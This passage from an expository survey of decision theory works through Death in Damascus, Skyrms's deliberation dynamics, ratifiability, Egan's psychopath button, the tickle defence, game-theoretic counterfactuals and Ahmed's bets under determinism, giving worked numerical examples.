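If he is fairly sure that he will go, he should stay, and vice versa. Here a change in act credence raises the value of one option and lowers the value of the other, whereas in Newcomb's problem it raises or lowers both together. EDT does not have this difficulty because it gives each option a value of 0.01, whatever p is.

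Adding a cost of travel breaks the tie for EDT, which then recommends staying. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) objects to CDT with a version in which the predictor is perfect and the journey costs $1,000. The man will die in either city, so staying seems clearly correct. Yet if he initially expects to stay, CDT recommends paying for the journey, as though Death could predict everything he does except this one decision.

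### Skyrms's model of deliberation

The man can notice that he is leaning towards Aleppo, and this tells him something about Death's book. Skyrms (1990), in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, models deliberation as a process that feeds such information back into the calculation. It works roughly as follows:

1. Calculate the expected utility of each option from your present credences.
2. Average these values, using your act credences as weights. The result is the value of the status quo, which is what you now expect to get from the decision.
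3. Raise your act credences for options that are better than the status quo, at the expense of the others.
4. Revise your credences about the world to fit your new act credences.
5. Repeat until no option is better than the status quo.

Skyrms says that a rule of this kind "seeks the good". Many rules do, and they differ in how far they move the act credences at each step. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the continuous form of a common one. In a version with separate steps, let c(A) be the amount by which option A exceeds the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. Then

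new credence in A = (k × old credence in A + c(A)) / (k + the sum of c over all options)

where a larger k makes the agent more cautious. Suppose k is 1 and the man begins with a credence of 0.9 that he will go to Aleppo. The status quo is worth 0.9 × 0.108 + 0.1 × 0.892 = 0.186. Staying exceeds this by 0.706 and going doesn't exceed it at all, so his new credence that he will go is 0.9/1.706 = 0.528. He then starts again from there:

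| | Credence that he will go | Go to Aleppo | Stay in Damascus | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.108 | 0.892 | 0.186 |
| After one step | 0.528 | 0.473 | 0.527 | 0.498 |
| After two | 0.513 | 0.487 | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| After three | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.506 | 0.500 |

His credence approaches 0.5, where the options tie and the rule no longer gives him a reason to change his mind. This equilibrium is stable because the rule would bring him back to it after a small disturbance. A less cautious man might never get there. If k is 0.1, he moves from 0.9 to 0.112, then back to 0.886, and ends up swinging between about 0.88 and 0.12 forever. Armendt points out that such swings need not last if the adjustments get smaller over time, and that they can't occur if the man adjusts his credences continuously.

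In *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, Pacuit reports Skyrms's view that the agent shouldn't simply act on his first calculation, because it would be incoherent to stop there if he thinks further feedback might change his decision.

At equilibrium the man still has to go somewhere, and the calculation doesn't determine where. He might just pick a city, or he might toss a coin, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If Death can't predict the coin, tossing it gives the man an even chance of survival. In Paul Weirich's version of the story, tossing a coin doesn't help, because Death knows if the man has tossed one and hunts him down wherever he is.

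*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) questions whether anyone could make near-perfect predictions in unstable problems, because deliberation there might amplify even tiny errors in a simulation. Whether deliberation amplifies them depends on the rule. With k at 1, a predictor who took the man's starting credence to be 0.89 instead of 0.9 would be off by only 0.002 after one step. Predicting how he breaks the tie looks harder, since his credences and utilities at equilibrium favour neither city.

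### Ratifiable decisions

Jeffrey proposed that an agent should judge each decision using the credences she would have after making it. A decision is ratifiable if, given those credences, no other act would be better than the one she has decided on. This test treats deciding and acting as separate events, so she can suppose she has decided on one act and ask how well she would do by performing another.

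Jeffrey hoped to use ratifiability to make EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Once the agent has decided, her credence that the million is there is the same whichever act she performs, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Only the decision to take both is therefore ratifiable. Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability doesn't always make EDT agree with CDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce argued that the reasons for requiring ratifiability are causal anyway.

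Causal decision theorists have also used the test, but in Death in Damascus neither pure option passes it. Once the man decides on Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0.01 and Damascus 0.99, and the values are reversed if he decides on Damascus. Tossing a coin is ratifiable if Death can't predict the result.

In other problems, too many decisions pass the test of whether you would stand by them once you had made them. Suppose a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $100 under the left cup if he expected you to choose left, or $10 under the right cup if he expected you to choose right. If you have decided on the right cup, its expected value is $9.90 and the left cup's is $1, so you would stand by your decision. If you have decided on the left cup, its expected value is $99 and the right cup's is 10 cents, so you would stand by that decision too. Skyrms's process leads you to the right cup if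 your initial credence that you will choose left is below about 0.083, and to the left cup if it is higher.

Schwarz asks whether every equilibrium is rationally acceptable, or only those an agent could reach by deliberating, or only the best by some measure. He prefers the last answer, and *When to take one box, when to take two* also treats an equilibrium's higher expected utility as a good reason to adopt it. In the cup example, that reason favours the left cup. But someone who is certain she will choose the right cup has to believe that the left one is probably empty, so CDT gives her no reason to switch.

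### The psychopath button

In 2007, Andy Egan argued that cases like these refute CDT. In his best-known example, Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath in the world. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose not pressing is worth 0, and pressing is worth 10 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is. Suppose also that his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.01 given that he doesn't.

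| Credence that he will press | Credence that he is a psychopath | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.029 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 0.086 | 0.091 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | −42.8 | 0 |
| almost 1 | 0.95 | −94.5 | 0 |

Pressing the button doesn't make anyone a psychopath, so CDT uses the credence in the second column for both options. Egan's argument is then roughly this:

1. At first, Paul thinks it very unlikely that he will press. Pressing therefore has the higher expected utility, and CDT endorses it.
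2. But if he is going to press, he should be confident that pressing will kill him.
3. It is irrational to choose the option that you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome.
4. So CDT endorses an irrational choice.

Most people agree that Paul shouldn't press, including many who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, finds Egan's cases compelling enough to justify a new theory that departs from CDT as little as possible.

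But the third step is too strong as a general rule. Whichever option the man in Damascus chooses, he will confidently expect it to cause the worse outcome, so the rule would make both options irrational. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, objects that Egan's analysis rules out every option in some problems.

### Joyce's and Armendt's replies

Joyce replied to Egan in 2012 that Paul must not choose on the basis of his initial credences. An agent should take any freely available information that bears on a decision into account before choosing, and Paul can get such information by noticing that pressing has begun to look attractive. This makes him more confident that he will press, and therefore that he is a psychopath. He should continue deliberating until doing so gives him no new information. On the figures above, this happens when his credence that he will press reaches 0.086, where the two options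 have equal expected utility. So CDT never recommends that he press, only that he pick one of the two options.

Armendt agrees that Paul's first credences don't settle what he should do later, but doesn't require him to keep deliberating until he reaches the equilibrium. His example is another of Egan's, in which a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, but the argument also applies to Paul. CDT endorses whichever act is best by the agent's current credences, so it endorses pressing while Paul thinks he is sane, and not pressing once he suspects that he isn't. Egan applies the earlier endorsement to the later state of mind. Armendt adds that the intuition against pressing comes from stopping Paul's deliberation at an arbitrary point, because if Paul becomes confident that he won't press, he will have reason to think he is sane after all, and pressing will look good again.

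Armendt accepts that if Paul had to act on his initial credences, pressing would be rational under CDT. That seems right if Paul has no time to notice what his choice suggests about him, because noticing would change those credences.

The tie is harder to accept. Egan's readers think that Paul should leave the button alone, but at equilibrium CDT permits him to press it, and if he does he will immediately have credence 0.95 that he has killed himself. Armendt advises agents who can see that their deliberation will end in a tie to "just pick". This does no harm in Death in Damascus, where the options are symmetrical, but Paul's options tie only while he thinks it unlikely that he will press. If he plans to decide by tossing a fair coin, his credence that he will press rises to 0.5. Unless he thinks that pressing because of a coin toss is no sign of psychopathy, his credence that he is a psychopath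 then rises to 0.48 and pressing is worth −42.8, so the options no longer tie and he has a strong reason not to toss the coin.

Frank Arntzenius tried to avoid this problem by treating equilibrium as a kind of choice. On his view, someone who acts with a rational credence of 0.086 that he will press, and 0.914 that he won't, performs a mixed act with those probabilities. Plommer (2015) objects in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that in many of these cases the proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account. Arntzenius also thinks that an act is less rational if the agent can foresee regretting it, and Joyce doesn't. Schwarz says that CDT requires Paul to be undecided and unsure whether he is a psychopath, not to decide to press. This is accurate, but Paul will still either press or not press.

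A causalist could instead deny that the intuition matters. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, then Egan's cases don't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* likewise defends CDT by appealing to what causalists already accept about Newcomb's problem. Causalists ignore the bad news that taking both boxes would bring in that problem, because the choice doesn't affect what is in the box. Pressing the button doesn't affect whether Paul is a psychopath either, so they should also ignore what pressing it would reveal about him. The argument is strong, but the cases differ in one respect. Someone who takes both boxes still thinks, after deciding, that this was the better option, whereas Paul, after deciding to press, will think he should have left the button alone.

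J. Dimitri Gallow and David Barnett have proposed a measure that uses this difference. An option's degree of ratifiability is the amount by which it beats the alternative, on the assumption that the agent chooses it:

| | Option | Degree of ratifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | 1,000 |
| | Take one box | −1,000 |
| Death in Damascus | Go to Aleppo | −0.98 |
| | Stay in Damascus | −0.98 |
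| Psychopath button | Press | −94.5 |
| | Don't press | −8.9 |

If an agent should choose the option with the higher degree, she should take both boxes and Paul should not press, which are the verdicts most two-boxers want. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Spencer argues that this measure sometimes rules out an option that the agent will take and that has better prospects than all the others.

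Any theory that avoids instability may also have to reject a plausible principle. Suppose that your choice doesn't influence whether some proposition E is true, and that two options are equally good if E is false. It seems that you can then ignore the possibility that E is false and choose whichever option is better if E is true. Orthodox CDT accepts this principle. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that, given some minimal assumptions, any theory that accepts it will be unstable in some cases.

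In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon combines the dynamic approach with a theory that lets agents give extra weight to bad outcomes. This would make Paul more reluctant to press. But unless his risk aversion were strong enough to rule out pressing from the start, it would only move the tie to a lower credence that he will press.

### The tickle defence

Evidentialists have also used the information that deliberation produces to argue that EDT recommends taking both boxes. Suppose the agent's left little finger tickles if and only if the million is in the opaque box. Once she knows whether it is tickling, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both.

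Real predictors don't provide a tickle. In the early 1980s, however, Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has something that does the same job, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a "metatickle". Write T for a full description of them, C for whatever causes both the prediction and the choice, and A for the choice:

1. If the agent is rational, C can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires.
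2. So once she knows T, learning C would tell her nothing more about her choice: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
3. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so her choice tells her nothing more about C, or about the prediction that C produced.
4. Her credence in the million is therefore the same given either act, and EDT favours taking both boxes by $1,000.

Lewis accepted that this works for fully rational agents who know their own minds. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't tell how strong their desires are until they act, or whose choices have other influences. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they lead to her choice.

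Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, thinks the largest gap is that Eells didn't explain where this self-knowledge comes from. Jeffrey had suggested that it comes from deliberating, because an agent acts on the credences she has at the end of deliberation rather than those she starts with. Skyrms tested this suggestion with his model and found that it fails.

Let g be the agent's credence in the million given that she takes one box, minus her credence in it given that she takes both. With the usual prizes, EDT favours one box whenever g is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed, in the spirit of Eells and Jeffrey, that g shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. Suppose b is her credence that she will take both boxes and g = 3.92 × b × (1 − b), so that g is 0.98 when she is evenly divided. Starting from there, she becomes more and more confident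 that she will take one box. But when b falls to about 0.00026, g is down to 0.001 and the options tie. If b fell any further, taking both boxes would look better and b would rise again. So she remains almost certain that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of taking both only if she was already almost certain of it when she began.

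Eells replied with a dynamic model in which the agent also feels some urgency to act, which keeps her from getting stuck in indecision. Huttegger objects that an agent's tendency to rush or procrastinate isn't part of her preferences about the boxes. Eells's model is therefore a new theory rather than a defence of EDT.

Huttegger instead drops the assumption that the correlation disappears only when the agent becomes certain what she will do. In his model, g shrinks as she learns more about her own inclinations, whatever her act credences are at the time. If g starts at 0.98 and halves at each stage of her deliberation, she leans towards taking one box for the first nine halvings. After the tenth, g is about 0.00096 and taking both boxes looks better, so from then on she becomes steadily more confident that she will take both. The details of the process hardly matter as long as g keeps falling.

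The argument fails if g stops falling too soon. Huttegger says this will happen when the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can find out by deliberating. Her choice then remains evidence about the prediction even after she has learned everything she can about her own beliefs and desires, so EDT may still favour taking one box. Huttegger considers this position uncomfortable, because the agent has to think that something other than her reasons helps determine what she does.

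The exception covers a lot of cases. Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor works, but many people imagine something like a brain scan, which could well detect things the agent can't. The predictor also needs very little extra knowledge. If he would be right more than 50.05% of the time even given everything the agent knows about herself, g stays above 0.001 and EDT recommends taking one box.

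Khan shows that Huttegger's reconciliation doesn't extend to Death in Damascus either, even if deliberation removes the correlation completely. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10, and Tereza, the agent, loses 1 by fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo. Let x be her credence that Death will be in Aleppo given that she stays, and y her credence that he will be there given that she flees. For an evidentialist, staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9(1 − y) − y = 9 − 10y, so fleeing is better only if x + y is less than 0.9.

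With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, x starts at 0.01 and y at 0.99. They converge as Tereza deliberates, and Khan thinks it most plausible that they meet at 0.5. Their sum then stays at 1 throughout, so staying is always better by 1 and Tereza becomes certain that she will stay. A causalist who follows Skyrms's process in the same situation ends up indifferent between fleeing and staying, with a credence of about 0.449 that she will flee. (Khan gives 0.474, but that doesn't fit these figures.) For the evidentialist to end there too, x and y would have to converge less directly and meet exactly when her credence that she will flee reached the causalist's final value.

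## Counterfactual choices in games

In Death in Damascus, only the man has a decision to make, because Death has already written his book. Game theory deals with situations where several people are deliberating and each person's result depends on what the others choose.

Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet but can't get in touch. Meeting at the café is worth 2 to Ann and 3 to Bob, meeting in the park is worth 3 to Ann and 2 to Bob, and missing each other is worth 0 to both. Game theorists model such a situation with a set of states, each specifying what every player chooses and believes. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno describes a state that fits this story, in which Ann goes to the café because she expects Bob there, and Bob goes to the park because he expects Ann there.

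Whether Ann's choice is rational depends on what she thinks Bob would have done if she had chosen the park. She expects to get 2 from her actual choice. If she thinks Bob would still have gone to the café, she would have expected 0 in the park, and her choice is rational. If she thinks he would have gone to the park too, she would have expected 3 there, and her choice is not rational. The state specifies only what she believes Bob is doing, so it does not settle which of these she thinks. Stalnaker (1996) points out in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that players have to reason about situations they know will never arise, but that game theorists have left much of this reasoning to informal commentary on their models.

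The standard answer is that Bob would have done the same. In 1987 the game theorist Robert Aumann defined rational choice by holding a player's beliefs about the others fixed while comparing her options, which amounts to assuming that her choice doesn't influence theirs. The philosopher William Harper, whom Bonanno quotes, said explicitly that "a causal independence assumption is part of the idealization". The assumption is usually reasonable when players choose without learning what the others have chosen, but it can be false, as in one of Bonanno's examples, where the other player is a computer that receives your choice as input and copies it.

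### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. These are Ann's payoffs, and the other player's are the mirror image:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Ann defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting dominates cooperating, yet both players would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Suppose that Ann and her psychological twin play in separate rooms, and that they are so alike that she is 90% confident they will choose the same, whichever choice she makes. By Jeffrey's formula, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. EDT therefore recommends cooperating, as it does whenever her confidence in a match is above 75%.

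For a causalist, Ann evaluates both options with the same credence p that her twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. The twin's choice plays the same part as the prediction in Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), the usual proof that no beliefs can justify a dominated choice works only if each player believes that the others' choices don't depend on hers.

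Some philosophers think Ann can reject that condition without believing in any strange influence. Wolfgang Spohn, who denied that agents have act credences, proposed that players may see their choices as effects of a common cause. On his theory, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. Bonanno supports the common-cause idea with a remark of Aumann's about games with three players. If Ann and Bob went to the same business school, Charles may expect them to act alike, even though he doesn't know what the school taught them and neither influences the other. Bonanno suggests that if Charles can reasonably believe this about Ann and Bob, Ann can believe it about herself and her twin without being irrational, even if the belief is far-fetched.

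A causalist can accept everything Charles believes, because his belief is only a conditional credence. Charles has no reason to think that Bob would change his approach if someone talked Ann out of her usual one. Ann is asking the same kind of counterfactual question about her twin, so the business school doesn't help her unless she has already accepted EDT's way of supposing.

Oliver Board gave a causal definition of rationality that doesn't specify the players' counterfactual beliefs. On his definition, Ann can rationally cooperate if she believes that her twin is cooperating but would defect if she defected, even if this belief is false. Board proved that his definition agrees with Aumann's if and only if players believe in causal independence. So the mathematics of games doesn't rule out cooperation by itself. Ruling it out also requires the claim that the players' choices are causally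 independent, which seems true for twins in separate rooms.

### Backward induction

When players take turns, a move can obviously influence what the others do later. The centipede game is the standard example. In this short version, whoever's turn it is can stop the game or continue:

| Move | Player | Payoffs if the player stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Ann 2, Bob 1 |
| 2 | Bob | Ann 1, Bob 4 |
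| 3 | Ann | Ann 4, Bob 3 |
| | Nobody stops | Ann 3, Bob 6 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end:

1. At move 3, Ann gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so she would stop.
2. At move 2, Bob can therefore expect 3 if he continues. He gets 4 by stopping, so he would stop.
3. At move 1, Ann can therefore expect 1 if she continues. She gets 2 by stopping, so she stops.

They end up with 2 and 1, although both would have done better if they had reached move 3.

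The second step relies on what Bob would think at move 2. But he gets to move only if Ann has continued, and according to the third step a rational Ann doesn't. If she does continue, he may therefore doubt that she will be rational at move 3. Let r be his credence, after she has continued once, that she would continue again. Continuing is worth 6r + 3(1 − r) = 3 + 3r to him, which is more than the 4 he gets by stopping if r is above 1/3. If Ann expects him to react this way, she should continue at move 1 and then stop at move 3, which gets her 4. But then continuing at move 1 was rational, and Bob was wrong to take it as a sign of irrationality.

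### Aumann and Stalnaker

Aumann proved in 1995 that backward induction follows from common knowledge of rationality, meaning that the players are all rational, all know this, all know that they all know it, and so on. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives the conditions: the game must be finite, every player must see all earlier moves, and no ties can matter to a player's choice.

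The theorem concerns strategies. A strategy is a plan for every point at which a player might have to move, including points that the plan itself keeps her from reaching. Ann's strategy in the centipede game might be "stop at move 1, and stop at move 3". Aumann required players to be substantively rational, which means that each player would act rationally at any point in the game if she were to reach it.

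At a round-table discussion in 1998, Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and Stalnaker stated a theorem that it does not. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2000) shows that both theorems are correct because Aumann and Stalnaker interpreted "if a player were to reach a given point in the game" differently.

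Halpern's example is a game in which Ann and Bob always get the same payoff:

| Move | Player | Payoff to each if the player stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 |
| 2 | Bob | 1 |
| 3 | Ann | 0 |
| | Nobody stops | 3 |

By backward induction, everyone continues and gets 3. But consider a state in which Ann stops at move 1, Bob would stop at move 2, Ann would continue at move 3, and both know all this.

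On Aumann's reading, we judge Bob's plan for move 2 by what he knows in the actual state. He knows that Ann would continue at move 3, so he would get 3 by continuing and only 1 by stopping. His plan is therefore irrational, so the state is not a counterexample to Aumann's theorem.

On Stalnaker's reading, we consider the nearest state in which Bob gets to move, much as in Stalnaker's account of conditionals. In that state Ann has done something that Bob was certain she wouldn't do, and he may no longer trust her to continue at move 3. If his credence that she would stop at move 3 and leave them both with nothing is above 2/3, he does better by stopping. So his plan to stop is rational. Ann knows that he would stop, so she is right to take 2 now rather than continue and get 1. Both players are rational at every point, and this is common knowledge, but they miss the outcome that they both like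 best.

Halpern recovers Aumann's theorem by adding a condition to Stalnaker's model. Roughly, reaching a point in the game must never lead a player to think the others might later make moves that he now rules out. Bob's loss of trust in Ann violates this condition.

Stalnaker's reading is the better one for Ann's own decision. She needs to know how Bob would respond if she continued, and that depends on what he would think of her after seeing her do it. Because her move influences his opinion, a causalist can't justify holding that opinion fixed. Bob might still keep the same opinion, for example if he thought her move was a slip of the hand, but his being rational doesn't imply that he would.

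In the centipede game above, if rationality is common knowledge, Ann has to stop at move 1 on either reading. Whatever people know is true, so if Ann does continue, Bob still knows that she is rational and would stop at move 3. He therefore stops, and Ann, who knows that he will, should not have continued. But suppose the players only believe that the other is rational, and may be mistaken about what the other will do. Bob might wrongly expect Ann to stop at move 1, and stop believing that she is rational when she continues. If Ann predicts this, she continues, Bob continues too, and she stops at move 3 with a payoff of 4. Both have acted rationally given their beliefs, and at the start each believed that the other was rational.

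Some game theorists restore backward induction by requiring players to keep believing that the others are rational as long as their moves allow it. When Ann continues in the centipede game, Bob should look for a sensible explanation, for example that she expects him to continue and plans to stop at move 3. That gives him a reason to stop at move 2, so she should stop at move 1. In Halpern's game, Ann would give up a sure 2 only in the hope of getting 3, so Bob should continue. This is an attractive way to interpret an opponent, but it requires a very charitable view of someone who has just made an unexpected move.

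Bonanno avoids these counterfactuals by specifying players' beliefs only at points they actually reach. He also leaves out beliefs about the choice a player is currently making, as Levi and Spohn would want. Before Ann moves, while both options are still open to her, she has beliefs about what will happen if she stops and if she continues. We can judge her move by those beliefs, without asking what she would have believed had she chosen differently. She still has to form an opinion about how Bob will respond if she continues, so this approach rephrases the question about Bob without making it much easier.

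### Translucent players

Bob can react to Ann's move in the centipede game because he sees it. In a game with simultaneous moves, he might notice that she has changed her mind. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call players translucent when others might notice such a change, in contrast to the opaque players of standard game theory. In their example, two firms each decide in a closed board meeting whether to sue the other. Suppose that suing gains a firm 1 and being sued costs it 20. Suppose also that the other firm would not otherwise sue, but there is a 10% chance that a decision to sue will leak and provoke it into suing too. The expected payoff from suing is then 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1, compared with 0 from not suing.

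To model this, Halpern and Pass add a function that picks out, for each state and each change of strategy, the state that would result once everyone had finished reacting. If the others' strategies and beliefs always stay the same, the model gives the results of ordinary game theory. If they can change in any way, common belief in rationality excludes much less, even if each player believes that the others would still be rational after she switched. At each stage of reasoning, it rules out a strategy only if that strategy's best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not ruled out, because it could bring Ann 2 and defecting could bring her as little as 1.

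Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, work out when cooperation is the better choice. Suppose Ann intends to cooperate and is wondering whether to defect instead. Let β be her credence that Bob will cooperate if she does, and α her credence that he would notice a change of mind, in which case he would defect. If she defects, he will cooperate only if he was going to anyway and notices nothing, which has probability β(1 − α). With the payoffs in the twin example, her options are worth:

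- Cooperate: 2β
- Defect: 3β(1 − α) + 1 × [1 − β(1 − α)] = 1 + 2β(1 − α)

Cooperating is better when αβ is greater than 1/2. If β is 0.9, the values are:

| Chance that Bob would notice (α) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

More generally, suppose each player can give up c so that the other gains b. Cooperating is then better when αβb is greater than c. In the payoffs above, b is 2 and c is 1. If b were 10, a chance of detection just above 11% would be enough.

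Causalists can accept this argument for cooperation, because Ann's change of mind would influence what Bob does. Her twin in the other room can't notice a change of mind, so α is 0 there and a causalist still recommends defecting. The argument also applies only to someone who already intends to cooperate, since a player who meant to defect all along has no change of mind for Bob to detect.

Many people do cooperate in experiments where they play strangers anonymously over a computer and nobody could detect a change of mind. Capraro and Halpern suggest that they bring along beliefs from everyday life, where faces and voices can reveal intentions. In support, they cite an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't know it. Translucency would explain the difference, since a change of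 mind can't affect a choice the other player has already made. But so would evidential reasoning, because once Ann knows her opponent's choice, her own is no longer evidence about it. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to measure how likely people think it is that others can detect their intentions, which Capraro and Halpern leave for future work.

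## Imagining another choice in a deterministic world

In Newcomb's problem, and in the case of the twins in separate rooms, CDT tells an agent to hold fixed whatever her choice does not influence. If determinism is true, she can't hold all of this fixed when she imagines choosing differently. Her choice today does not influence the laws of nature or the state of the world ten million years ago, but those laws and that state together entail what she chooses. A world where she chooses differently must therefore differ from ours in its laws or in its past.

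In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces the difficulty to the general fact that several things an agent can't control may together entail something she can. Gallow gives an example that doesn't involve determinism. Suppose you leave a coin in your pocket all day. It doesn't land heads, and nothing you could have done would have ensured that it did. The same goes for tails. But it was up to you that it landed neither way, because you could have tossed it.

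### A small miracle or a slightly different past

In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) sets out the problem as an argument. Suppose that determinism is true and you did not blink just now.

1. If you had blinked, the distant past would have been exactly as it was.
2. If you had blinked, the actual laws of nature would still have been true.
3. If certain things would have been true, so would anything that follows from them.
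4. It follows from the distant past and the laws that you did not blink.
5. So if you had blinked, you would not have blinked.

Even someone who thinks that determinism rules out free choice has reason to resist this conclusion, because similar reasoning applies to a deterministic world that contains only dominoes, and we are good at working out how many of them would fall if they were arranged differently. Dorr also sees no good reason to give up the principle in step 3, which leaves the claims about the past and the laws as the ones to question.

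Lewis rejected the claim about the laws because his priorities for judging nearness allow a small violation of law if it keeps the past exactly the same. If you had blinked, a "small miracle" would have occurred a few seconds earlier, perhaps the firing of a neuron that did not actually fire, so our laws are not strictly true in that world. No miracle is needed if you actually did blink.

Dorr rejects the claim about the past. He holds that if you had blinked, the laws would have been the same, but history would have been slightly different all the way back. Lewis had doubted that such a history could stay close to ours for long, because small differences tend to grow. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, later states of the world vary continuously with the initial state. So for any finite stretch of time, some other initial state is close enough to ours to keep the two histories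 as similar as we like. This preserves most of what we ordinarily hold fixed. For example, it can still be true that if John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months. Continuity doesn't guarantee that one of these histories ends in a blink, but the growth of small differences that worried Lewis makes this plausible, since a microscopic difference can grow into a blink at the right moment.

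Both views have odd consequences. McNamara quotes Dorr's example of Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is true. His opponent Nancy thinks the law has isolated exceptions. If someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, then on Lewis's view Nancy would have been right, while on Dorr's view the early universe would have been different. Dorr finds the second consequence easier to accept because only the exact arrangement of atoms would differ, and people don't devote their careers to discovering that.

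### Betting on the laws

Ahmed devised two bets to show that these oddities lead CDT to give bad advice. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, present the bet on the laws as a choice about how to end a paper. A scientist has strong evidence for a system of deterministic laws, L, and her credence in it is, say, 0.99. In her conclusion she can endorse L or deny it. Being right is worth 1 to her, being wrong is worth 0, and she cares about nothing else. She should obviously endorse L. But if she uses Lewis's counterfactuals, CDT tells her to deny it:

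1. Suppose L is true and she is going to endorse it. The past and L then entail that she endorses it.
2. In the nearest world where she denies L, the past is the same. L must be false there, since otherwise she would endorse it.
3. So if she denied L, she would be right, just as she is right to endorse it.
4. Suppose instead that L is true and she is going to deny it. She will be wrong. In the nearest world where she endorses L, it is false, so she would be wrong there too.
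5. Finally, suppose L is false. It would normally still be false if she chose differently, so she would be right to deny it and wrong to endorse it. (In the rare exceptions, the options do equally well.)

To add some more numbers, suppose her credence that she will endorse L, given that it is true, is 0.9:

| Situation | Her credence | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 0.891 | right | right |
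| L is true and she denies it | 0.099 | wrong | wrong |
| L is false | 0.01 | wrong | right |

Endorsing L is worth 0.891 and denying it is worth 0.891 + 0.01 = 0.901. The difference is her credence that L is false, and it doesn't depend on how likely she thinks she is to endorse L. Schwarz imagines a colleague asking such a person why she rejected a theory she believes. She would have to answer that if she had accepted the theory, it would have been false.

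Dorr's counterfactuals avoid this result. On his view, L would have the same truth value whichever conclusion she wrote, so endorsing L is worth 0.99 and denying it is worth 0.01.

### Betting on the past

Ahmed presents the bet on the past in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Let P be the proposition that on a certain day about ten million years ago, the world was in one of the states that, under the actual laws, lead to the agent taking Bet 2 today. She is certain that determinism is true, so she knows that if P is false, the past and the laws lead to her taking Bet 1. In Williamson and Sandgren's version, the payoffs in dollars are:

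| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 2 | −10 |

P concerns only the distant past. On Lewis's view, the distant past would be the same whichever bet she took, so she uses the same credence p in P for both:

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: 2p − 10(1 − p) = 12p − 10

Bet 1 is better by 9 − p, which is at least 8, so CDT recommends it.

Ahmed thinks this is absurd. The agent knows in advance that everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 gains $2. A bookmaker could keep collecting dollars from anyone willing to keep taking Bet 1. To win $10, she would have to take Bet 1 when the past and the laws entail that she takes Bet 2, which would violate a law of nature. Bet 1 is therefore in effect a bet at ten to one that the laws will fail, and she is certain that they won't. Ahmed tried the example on people in seminars and pubs, and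 all of them preferred Bet 2. The causalists among them insisted that CDT must recommend Bet 2 too.

Causalists could argue that the table should leave out the two outcomes the agent knows are impossible, which leaves a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $2 for Bet 2. Ahmed answers that CDT has to include the impossible outcomes. If the agent's credence in P is 0.5, then on Lewis's view her credence that she would win $10 by taking Bet 1 is also 0.5, although she is certain that she will not take Bet 1 and win. Causalists already count such outcomes when they recommend taking both boxes against a predictor who is certain to be right.

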